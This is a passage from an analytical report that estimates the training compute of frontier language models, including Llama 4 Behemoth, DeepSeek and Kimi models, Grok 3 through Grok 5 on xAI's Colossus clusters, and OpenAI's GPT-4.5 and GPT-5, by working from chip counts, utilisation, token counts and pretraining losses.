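At that speed, 5.2e25 FLOP takes about 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days. If the run reached 390 trillion only in good stretches and its average speed was closer to Maverick's, it would have lasted about 70 days. Meta did not publish the duration, so this calculation cannot confirm the token count. At the reported speed, training on 22 trillion tokens would have taken 35 days and training on 40 trillion would have taken 64, and both durations are believable.

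A commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* identifies the chips as H100s and puts their utilisation at about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Llama 3.1 405B had about twice that utilisation, but in a 16-bit format with half the peak speed, so Meta gained little speed per chip by switching to FP8. Meta used about twice as many chips as for Llama 3.1 405B, so a run of the same length would have doubled the compute. The estimate of 1.4 times as much implies that Behemoth's run was about 30% shorter. The commenter also says Meta should have had more than 100,000 H100s by then.

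Raw compute may understate the difference between the two models. The commenter estimates that Behemoth's design gets about three times as much out of each operation as a dense model, in which every parameter is active for every token. That would give Behemoth about four times the effective compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The commenter also estimates that 35 trillion tokens would be compute-optimal for a model of Behemoth's shape, close to the 30 trillion in Meta's mixture. These estimates are rough, and Behemoth's reported performance gives little reason to think Meta achieved the full gain.

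In April 2025, Meta said that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and math benchmarks. Behemoth had already begun post-training, so most of the pretraining was probably complete. In May, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Meta had postponed the release first to June and then to the fall or later, though it had never publicly committed to a date.

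The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance. According to Slashdot's summary of that report, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, the teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests after Meta announced its superintelligence lab. It also reports that the lab's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, whose weights Meta would not publish. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a spokesperson responded that Meta would continue to release leading open models but had never released everything it developed.

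Meta never released Behemoth. Meta's download page, *Llama 4 models*, offers Scout and Maverick. Outsiders therefore cannot check Behemoth's size or benchmark scores, and Meta has not replaced the preliminary compute estimate with a final one. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta aborted the model because of poor performance, a slightly stronger claim than the press reports of halted tests. Llama 3.1 405B remains the released Llama model with the most training compute.

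### What Meta has disclosed since

Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model. *Life After Llama* lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta did claim that its new methods could match Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Since Maverick took about 2.2e24 FLOP, the claim means that Meta could now train a model of that quality with less than about 2.2e23 FLOP. Muse Spark is a stronger model, and its training compute can't be worked out from this claim. Maverick is also easy to beat on this measure because Meta trained it on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, compared with roughly 100 for Behemoth. This reduced the compute needed to run Maverick but used far more training compute than its quality required. Part of the tenfold saving could therefore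 come just from a better balance of model size and training data.

Muse Spark was also the first step on Meta's "scaling ladder", in which each generation tests the company's methods before Meta trains a larger model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the October 2026 models of that name as the next step. This suggests that they used more compute than Muse Spark, but gives no way to calculate how much. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) says the first phase of Meta's gigawatt-scale Prometheus cluster made the Muse models possible, but the cluster's size would give only an upper limit on the compute they used.

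Meta became somewhat more open three days after it introduced Muse Wonder, when its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) adds that Meta trained the model on GB300 chips, one generation newer than the H100, and that each token passes through eight of 256 experts. Neither post gives the number of training tokens or chip-hours.

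Given its active parameter count, Muse Spark Open would have needed about 2.5e23 FLOP for every trillion tokens of pretraining. That comes to 5.5e24 FLOP if Meta used as many tokens as it did for Maverick, and about 1.0e25 if it used as many as for Scout. Matching the compute of Llama 3.1 405B through pretraining alone would require about 150 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Meta used for Scout. Muse Spark Open therefore probably took less pretraining compute than Llama 3.1 405B, despite coming out more than two years later. Reinforcement learning could raise the total considerably, but Meta has not said how much it used.

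### Other open-weight models

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM-5) publish both active parameter counts and token counts in their technical documents, so the same calculation works for their models.

| Model | Release | Active / total parameters | Pretraining tokens | Computed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37B / 671B | 14.8T | 3.3e24 |
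| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32B / 1T | 15.5T | 3.0e24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32B / 1T | about 30T | 5.9e24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40B / 744B | 28.5T | 6.8e24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49B / 1.6T | more than 32T | 9.4e24 |

DeepSeek also reported that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. That works out to about 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, 30% faster than Meta's chips ran for Maverick. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot continued training the Kimi K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, so about half of K2.5's total training compute dates from 2025.

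All five models took about as much compute as Scout and Maverick or a few times more, and all took much less than Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a quarter as much pretraining compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek's pretraining compute grew about 2.2x a year. The newer models are far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, so their developers clearly improved them in ways other than adding compute.

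The compute gap between open and closed models depends heavily on which estimates one accepts. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released two months after DeepSeek-V3, took 4.6e26 FLOP to train, 140 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5e26 FLOP, 50 times the figure for Kimi K2, but Epoch labels that estimate speculative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.4e25 FLOP, would have used only about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The gaps for both Claude models may be smaller, since Kaplan has said that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The estimates for Opus 4 and Grok 3 are still 16 and 49 times the figure for the most compute-intensive open model in the table, which came out about a year after both.

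A closed model's training compute cannot be inferred from that of an open model with similar scores. Meta's Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B perform similarly as base models, but their training compute differs by a factor of 17. A closed model could, like Maverick, have few active parameters and a large teacher, or it could be a large model trained directly. The speeds that Meta and DeepSeek achieved per chip are more useful, because they provide realistic utilisation values for estimating a closed model's compute when only its cluster and training time are known. But these speeds are for pretraining, and Meta's Llama 4 disclosures give no basis for estimating how much compute other developers have since spent on reinforcement learning.

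## Grok 3 and Grok 4 on xAI's Colossus cluster

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), has not published active parameter or token counts for its recent Grok models, so their training compute can't be calculated the way Llama 4's can. But Musk and his engineers have said a good deal about the hardware. xAI trained both Grok 3 (February 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025) on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP of training compute. Estimates of how far it exceeded that figure rely on remarks from livestreams and social media, several of which conflict.

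### The cluster

Musk announced on September 2, 2024 that Colossus had come online with 100,000 H100s, 122 days after work began. Fortune (2024) reported that he planned to double it to 200,000 chips, including 50,000 H200s, within a few months. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the two count equally in FLOP estimates.

xAI pretrained Grok 3 on the original 100,000 chips. The number and type of chips available for Grok 4 are less clear. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the cluster reached 200,000 chips in February 2025, after a 92-day expansion, but SiliconANGLE (2025), citing xAI, reports that the count passed 200,000 only in May. The xAI page also gives the number of chips in the connected cluster as both 200,000 and 180,000, and calls all of them H100s. By September 2025, Colossus had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 of Nvidia's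 newer GB200s, with a total power capacity of about 300 megawatts, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

### Three estimates for Grok 3

In January 2025, Musk said that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, with ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware. xAI had released Grok 2 the previous August. At the launch of Grok 3 in February, xAI's researchers put the increase at 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Two days later, xAI claimed "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" in its written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), but did not name those models.

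| Estimate | Basis | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to Grok 2 | 10 × 3.0e25 | 3.0e26 |
| Chips and time | 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation | 3.1e26 |
| Epoch AI | Training time on 100,000 H100s, and a ratio of about 15 | 4.6e26 |

The second estimate uses the H100's 16-bit peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, the value that Epoch AI uses to convert compute into cost:

100,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

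The 90-day duration and 40% utilisation are both assumptions. The duration fits a press figure of about 200 million GPU-hours, which is 83 days on 100,000 chips. R&D World describes that figure as reported, and Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributes it to xAI. According to *Compute-intensive models*, NVIDIA achieved 41–42% utilisation when it trained Nemotron-4 340B on up to 6,144 H100s. High utilisation is harder to maintain on a cluster 16 times as large, so 40% is, if anything, slightly high for Colossus.

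Epoch's documentation explains most of the difference between its estimate and the other two. Its database entry cites the training time on 100,000 H100s and xAI's statements that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much as Grok 2. Epoch used the top of the range xAI gave at the launch, while the first estimate uses the bottom. Epoch's 4.6e26 FLOP would take about 136 days on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Colossus had been online for 168 days when xAI launched Grok 3, which is long enough, but Musk had declared pretraining complete before the launch. For the estimate to hold, either some of the work came after his statement or utilisation was above 40%. If the press figure for GPU-hours is right, Epoch's estimate requires 65% utilisation in a 16-bit format, or about half that in an 8-bit format. xAI did not give the number format in its announcement.

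The first two estimates agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because no one has measured Grok 2's compute independently. Epoch derived its figure of 3.0e25 for Grok 2 from xAI's comparisons of Grok 2 with GPT-4 and Grok 3, so its two Grok figures, which have a ratio of 15.7, depend on each other. If 4.6e26 is right for Grok 3 and the true ratio is ten, the Grok 2 estimate rises to 4.6e25 and the Grok 3 estimate stays the same.

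Reports disagree on how many GPUs xAI used to train Grok 2. Musk said in 2024 that training took about 20,000 H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics, while Fortune reported about 15,000. In Business Today's account of the Grok 3 launch, an engineer recalls that cooling and power problems had limited the number running at once to barely 8,000. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, clusters of those three sizes would perform 6.2e25, 4.6e25 and 2.5e25 FLOP.

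Grok 3's size allows a rough check on the estimates of its training compute. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which is double the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4 according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网). Grok 3 would then have about 3 trillion. If one eighth of them were active for each token, 3.1e26 FLOP would correspond to about 140 trillion training tokens, and 4.6e26 to more than 200 trillion. By comparison, Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. This favours the lower compute estimates, though not decisively, because xAI may have repeated data or activated a larger share of the parameters.

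Epoch labels its estimate "Confident", meaning within a factor of three, or between 1.5e26 and 1.4e27 FLOP. All three estimates fall inside that range, and even its lower end is about three times the estimate for Gemini Ultra, so Grok 3 was almost certainly the largest training run of its time. The trend line from GPT-4 gives 3.0e26 FLOP for mid-February 2025 at 4x a year and 4.7e26 at 5x, which happen to be almost exactly the lowest and highest of the three estimates.

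### Epoch's figures for Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before. The announcement also credits new infrastructure and algorithms with making training six times as compute-efficient.

Musk claimed much more on the livestream, where R&D World quotes him as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", after one tenfold increase to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4. If he meant total FLOP, Grok 4 took about 3e27, which is more than Colossus could have delivered. In the 140 days between the two written announcements, 200,000 chips at 40% utilisation would perform 9.6e26 FLOP. Adding Epoch's 4.6e26 for Grok 3 brings the total to only 1.4e27. Using 8-bit operations throughout those 140 days would raise it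 to about 2.4e27, still short of 3e27.

The second tenfold increase makes more sense if it refers only to reinforcement learning (RL). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* describes it this way, reporting that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed that xAI had used ten times as much RL compute as any rival model, but outsiders cannot check this because most rivals had not published their figures.

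Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5e26 FLOP, and in September 2026 it still described this as the largest known training run. Its separate analysis of the resources used to train the model starts from a figure of 246 million H100-hours. It based this figure on what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up, and it warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

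Together, the two figures imply a utilisation of

5e26 ÷ (246e6 × 3,600 × 9.89e14) ≈ 57%

That utilisation is high for a 16-bit format. It exceeds Epoch's own typical range of 30–50% and is more than twice what Meta achieved with Maverick. It is even less plausible for a run with a long RL stage, which tends to lower utilisation. If xAI trained with 8-bit operations, the same speed would be an unremarkable 29% or so of the peak. Otherwise, the estimate of H100-hours is too low or the estimate of FLOP is too high. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, 246 million H100-hours yield 3.5e26 FLOP.

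Epoch's energy estimate multiplies the H100-hours by each chip's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other hardware such as switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about 0.75 because chips rarely draw their maximum:

246e6 hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

An average of 31 wind turbines would produce that much electricity in a year, based on Epoch's figure for an average turbine. Colossus ran mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time, and Epoch estimates emissions of about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. It estimates that power generation and the data centre together used about 750 million litres of water.

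Epoch estimated the cost of the run in two ways. Renting H100s at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives a median of $490 million. Adding the chips' depreciation during the run to the cost of electricity also gives $490 million, of which electricity makes up only about $40 million at Epoch's assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The match suggests that the cost per chip-hour is about right, but it isn't evidence for the number of chip-hours, because both methods use the same uncertain estimate of that number.

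### The dispute over the launch chart

A bar chart on the opening slide of the Grok 4 livestream showed Grok 4 using the same amount of compute for pretraining as Grok 3, and about as much again for RL. No developer had previously claimed so much RL for a leading model. However, the slide was ambiguous about the unit, and the total differs considerably depending on which unit was meant.

If the bars showed FLOP, Grok 4 took twice as much compute as Grok 3's pretraining, or 6.2e26 FLOP using the chips-and-time estimate. Soon after the launch, one analyst argued that the bars almost certainly showed chip-time. During RL, a reasoning model writes sequences of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, which the analyst estimated cuts utilisation to between a quarter and a third of its pretraining level. On this reading, three months of RL would add only about 9e25 FLOP to pretraining of 3e26, for a total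 of about 4e26.

The analyst also pointed to xAI's prices, which for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A model can process all of its input at once, much as it does in pretraining, but has to generate output token by token, as it does in RL. If the fivefold difference in price reflects the difference in chip-time per token, RL would add only a fifth of pretraining's FLOP, about 6e25. This evidence is rather indirect, because companies set prices for many reasons.

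Limited memory was probably another handicap. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs 3 terabytes for the parameters alone. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes, so xAI would have had to split the model across several servers, and connections between servers are slower than those between chips in the same server. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough for a model of that size, but xAI apparently had too few of them, for too short a time, to use them for most of Grok 4's training.

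The timing also suggests that RL matched pretraining in chip-time rather than in FLOP. Three months of pretraining on 100,000 chips is 216 million chip-hours, which 200,000 chips can complete in 45 days of RL. To match pretraining in FLOP at a third to a quarter of the utilisation, the same chips would have needed 135 to 180 days. Only 140 days passed between the announcements of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI may not have had all 200,000 chips until May. The main reason for doubt is xAI's claim that training became six times as compute-efficient. If part of that gain came from keeping the chips busier during RL, the RL stage could have used more FLOP than the analyst assumed. Gains from better algorithms would not change the FLOP count.

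| Reading of the evidence | Pretraining (FLOP) | RL (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart in chip-time | 3.1e26 | 0.6e26–1.0e26 | 3.7e26–4.1e26 |
| Epoch AI | not stated | not stated | about 5e26 |
| Chart in FLOP | 3.1e26 | 3.1e26 | 6.2e26 |
| Musk's "100 times" Grok 2, taken literally | not stated | not stated | 3.0e27 |

The chip-time reading is more convincing. If Grok 3's pretraining took about 3.1e26 FLOP, that reading makes a total near 4e26 for Grok 4 more likely than one above 6e26. With Epoch's higher figure for Grok 3, it gives 5.6e26 to 6.2e26. Epoch's total for Grok 4 is only about 8% above its estimate for Grok 3, which leaves little compute for RL if xAI repeated or reused all of Grok 3's pretraining.

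If the two stages took equal chip-time, the estimated FLOP is lower but the estimated cost is higher. Two stages of 216 million H100-hours each total 432 million, far more than Epoch's 246 million. At Epoch's rates, they would cost about $860 million and use about 540 GWh. Average utilisation would be 26%, which is much more plausible than 57%.

Some of that money may have paid for Grok 3. The two models have the same prices and reportedly the same number of parameters, so xAI may have built Grok 4 on Grok 3's base model. If so, Epoch's counting rules would still include the full pretraining in Grok 4's total, but xAI would have already done roughly three quarters of the 4e26 FLOP by early 2025. The new training would have used less than 1e26 FLOP, which is less than Grok 3's training run used.

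### Grok 5 and Colossus 2

xAI started on a second cluster, Colossus 2, before it finished Grok 4. It bought a warehouse in Memphis on March 7, 2025, and by late August the site had about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for some 110,000 GB200s according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so that many could perform about 8.5e26 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. Colossus 2 also supplies computing power to Anthropic, according to a SpaceX filing that 凤凰网 cites, so its full size is not a guide to what xAI can spend on a Grok model.

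Musk originally planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In April, he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He has not said which of them will become Grok 5, and claims that it will be the larger one are speculation. In August, he said that the training data would include everything SpaceX had produced in 25 years. On November 10, he suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that it was still unreleased in early December 2026, and that xAI had not announced its final parameter count, active parameters or training compute. Musk has also said that his team spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training, RL and serving models in C and C++, which may account for some of the delay.

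The models xAI released in 2026 seem to be smaller. Grok 4.5 came out in July and was the first that the company trained with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Its base model, V9, has a reported 1.5 trillion parameters (Free Press Journal, *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*), half the figure reported for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*), and Grok 4.8 was in beta in early December. A smaller model can still take more compute if its developer trains it on enough data or with enough RL. But Epoch named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September, when both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 were already out.

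No one has published a credible compute estimate for Grok 5, but its possible sizes give a rough idea. Grok 3's pretraining took between 3.1e26 and 4.6e26 FLOP. If Grok 5 activates the same share of its parameters as Grok 3, its pretraining compute would grow from there in proportion to the number of parameters with the same amount of data, or with the square of that number if xAI increases the data at the same rate.

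| Total parameters | Same data as Grok 3 (FLOP) | Data increased in proportion (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 6.2e26–9.3e26 | 1.2e27–1.9e27 |
| 10 trillion | 1.0e27–1.5e27 | 3.4e27–5.2e27 |

These figures leave out RL, which could add a lot of compute. They would be lower if xAI made its newer models sparser, with a smaller share of active parameters, as it may well have done. Any of the results would exceed Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. But if Grok 5 comes out in early February 2027, the trend line from GPT-4 will be at about 4.7e27 FLOP, even at 4x a year. Pretraining alone would reach that level only for the 10-trillion-parameter model, with more than three times as much data as Grok 3 and a starting figure near Epoch's.

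## OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. Every earlier GPT had taken more than the one before it. Grok 4, which xAI launched four weeks before GPT-5, had probably taken more than any previous model. OpenAI has not published training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of five or more.

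| Model | Release | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Reported chips and training time |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2e25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | Benchmark scores |
| o1 | December 2024 (preview in September) | above 1e25 | Judgement |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | above 1e25 | Judgement |
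| o3 | April 2025 | above 1e25 | Judgement |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | not listed | |

These figures come from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP as of mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out. The list gives no figure for o1 or o3 because Epoch's benchmark method does not work for reasoning models, but Epoch assumes that OpenAI built both on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts o3 at less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6.3e25 FLOP at most. Epoch includes GPT-4.1 in the list because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. This is weak evidence for including it, since GPT-5 probably outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute.

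### A hundredfold with each number

According to OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, each whole number in the GPT series represented about 100 times as much compute as the last. GPT-4 roughly fit this pattern, using an estimated 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Another hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at 2.1e27 FLOP; Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a rounder figure of about 1e27. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so an increase that large would have required compute to grow 6.8x a year, well above the long-run trend of 4–5x.

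OpenAI would also have struggled to find the chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months to finish such a run. OpenAI needed many of its chips to serve customers and run experiments, and he said that committing half its chips to one run for three months "would be pretty irresponsible."

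The chip shortage explains why GPT-5 did not use 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, but not why it used less than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already found enough chips for a run the size of GPT-4.5's.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 took

Epoch estimated from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores that the model was trained with 6.4e25 FLOP. In Epoch's tests of the method, nine in ten estimates were within a factor of five, which would put GPT-4.5 between 1.3e25 and 3.2e26 FLOP. The method usually overestimates compute for newer models, but it may have underestimated it for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's staff said they were now short of some kinds of data rather than compute, so some of the added compute may have raised the scores less than it would have in earlier models.

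Epoch AI's other statements about GPT-4.5 imply a larger run than the 6.4e25 FLOP in its list. The same list justifies the estimate for Claude Opus 4 partly by comparison with "next-generation" models, naming GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 together, although it puts Grok 3 at seven times the compute of GPT-4.5. In its essay, Epoch AI also expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $500 million buys 3.6e26 FLOP, and the $200 million pretraining cost in the essay's worked example buys 1.4e26. A run of 6.4e25 FLOP would have cost only about $90 million on the same assumptions.

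Epoch's earlier cost estimate assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that hardware would deliver 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP, with a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s delivering 3.1e26. A figure as low as 6.4e25 requires the smallest cluster, the shortest run and a utilisation of only 21%. These hardware figures are guesses, though.

The best first-hand evidence comes from a talk by the team that trained GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team needed more compute than any one cluster could provide, so it had to train across several. Its goal was "another 10x jump." He also said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4, and that the run was at the edge of what its systems could handle. The projected time to completion started at around two years, according to Lockwood's excerpts, and fell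 as engineers fixed problems during the run.

Training across several clusters is hard to reconcile with a total of 6.4e25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, about 19,000 H100s could deliver that in 100 days, compared with the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. OpenAI might have needed several clusters if it used older chips, since the same run would take about 60,000 A100s. Because of the slow start, average utilisation may also have been well below 40%, which would lower the hardware-based estimates.

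Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1e26 FLOP. The name GPT-4.5 fits that figure if a full version number stands for a hundredfold increase, because a tenfold increase is half of that step on a logarithmic scale. The threefold increase on Epoch's list would be only a quarter of a step. But it is unclear from Tootoonchian's remark whether the jump was in FLOP alone or also included better methods. If OpenAI's methods had become three times as efficient since GPT-4, a run of 7e25 FLOP would have been equivalent to a tenfold increase. A figure between 1e26 and 4e26 FLOP still seems more likely than the one on Epoch's list, mainly because the run needed several clusters.

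### What the pretraining losses reveal

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on the quality of its base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes pretraining loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards, and shares the company's own results as a first step (Pachocki, 2026). The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The GPT-4.5 team had already called the internal codebase its best test of this kind, because outsiders have never seen it, so models are unlikely to have memorized it.

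Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in the test text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, then averages the results. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 40.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.876 to 41.6%.

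The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the losses of four of the models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These figures, from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), strongly suggest that o1 and GPT-4o share a base model. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), so two models built on the same base have the same loss however much RL each one gets. If o1 and GPT-4o do share a base, o1's total training compute is GPT-4o's pretraining compute plus the compute OpenAI used for reasoning training. Using Epoch's figure of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, o1's total would be about 3.8e25 FLOP if reasoning training added 1%, and about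 4.6e25 FLOP if it added 20%.

The loss for o3 is only 0.002 lower. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o's base a little further or pretrained a new base of about the same quality. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as separate recent base models, but calls its account of how the models are related a best guess. Some observers suspect that GPT-4.1 also reused GPT-4o's base.

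GPT-4.5 clearly had a new and better base model, with a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. Cotra and Denain find that loss fell by an average of about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so the improvement over GPT-4o amounted to more than a year's typical progress in nine months. According to Weights & Biases, the team had expected even small improvements in loss to matter a great deal, because a model that predicts unseen text better must have learned more of the structure behind it.

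The evidence for GPT-5 is indirect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after GPT-5. If GPT-5 had been built on a much better base model than GPT-4's, OpenAI would presumably have kept that base for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's base was therefore probably closer in quality to GPT-4o's than to GPT-4.5's.

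Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the losses may not be adjusted for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some of the improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. Neither problem is likely to explain why GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, or why GPT-4.5's is so much lower.

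Losses cannot be converted into FLOP without further information. Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose that loss falls with training compute C as

L = E + A × C^−0.05

where A is a constant and E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent is an assumption. The floor is unknown, but it must be below 0.732, the loss of an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026. If the floor is zero, going from 0.904 to 0.876 takes 1.9 times as much compute. If it is 0.6, it takes 6.9 times as much, and if it is 0.7, 19 times. Starting from Epoch's figure for GPT-4o, those ratios put GPT-4.5 at 7e25, 2.6e26 and 7e26 FLOP, a range that includes nearly every estimate discussed above. Better data or methods could also have produced part of the improvement without any extra compute.

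### Whether GPT-5 took less

Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but gives no figure for GPT-5. One way to test this claim is to assume that GPT-5's pretraining took about as much compute as GPT-4o's, 3.8e25 FLOP, and calculate how much post-training compute OpenAI could have added before the total passed GPT-4.5's.

| Estimate for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Basis | Multiple of GPT-4 | Room for GPT-5's post-training (FLOP) |
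|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores | 3x | 2.6e25 (0.7x its pretraining) |
| 1.4e26 | $200 million of pretraining | 7x | 1.0e26 (2.7x) |
| 2.1e26 | "10x jump" taken as FLOP | 10x | 1.7e26 (4.5x) |
| 3.1e26 | 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 15x | 2.7e26 (7x) |

If the lowest figure for GPT-4.5 is correct, the claim that GPT-5 used less training compute is uncertain. If OpenAI used as many FLOP for post-training as for pretraining, GPT-5's total would be 7.6e25, more than GPT-4.5's. If it instead gave the two stages equal chip-time, the total would probably be around 5e25, because chips perform fewer operations per hour during RL. If any of the higher figures is correct, GPT-5 would have exceeded GPT-4.5 only if post-training used several times as much compute as pretraining. Epoch's conclusion is therefore probably right, but only because GPT-4.5 probably used more compute than Epoch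 lists.

GPT-5's pretraining could also have been much larger than GPT-4o's. A model that is cheap to run can take a lot of compute to train if the developer overtrains it. One analyst sketched an extreme case soon after the launch, in which GPT-5 had about 250 billion active parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 310 trillion tokens, ten times the compute-optimal amount. Its pretraining would have taken

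6 × 250e9 × 310e12 ≈ 4.7e26 FLOP

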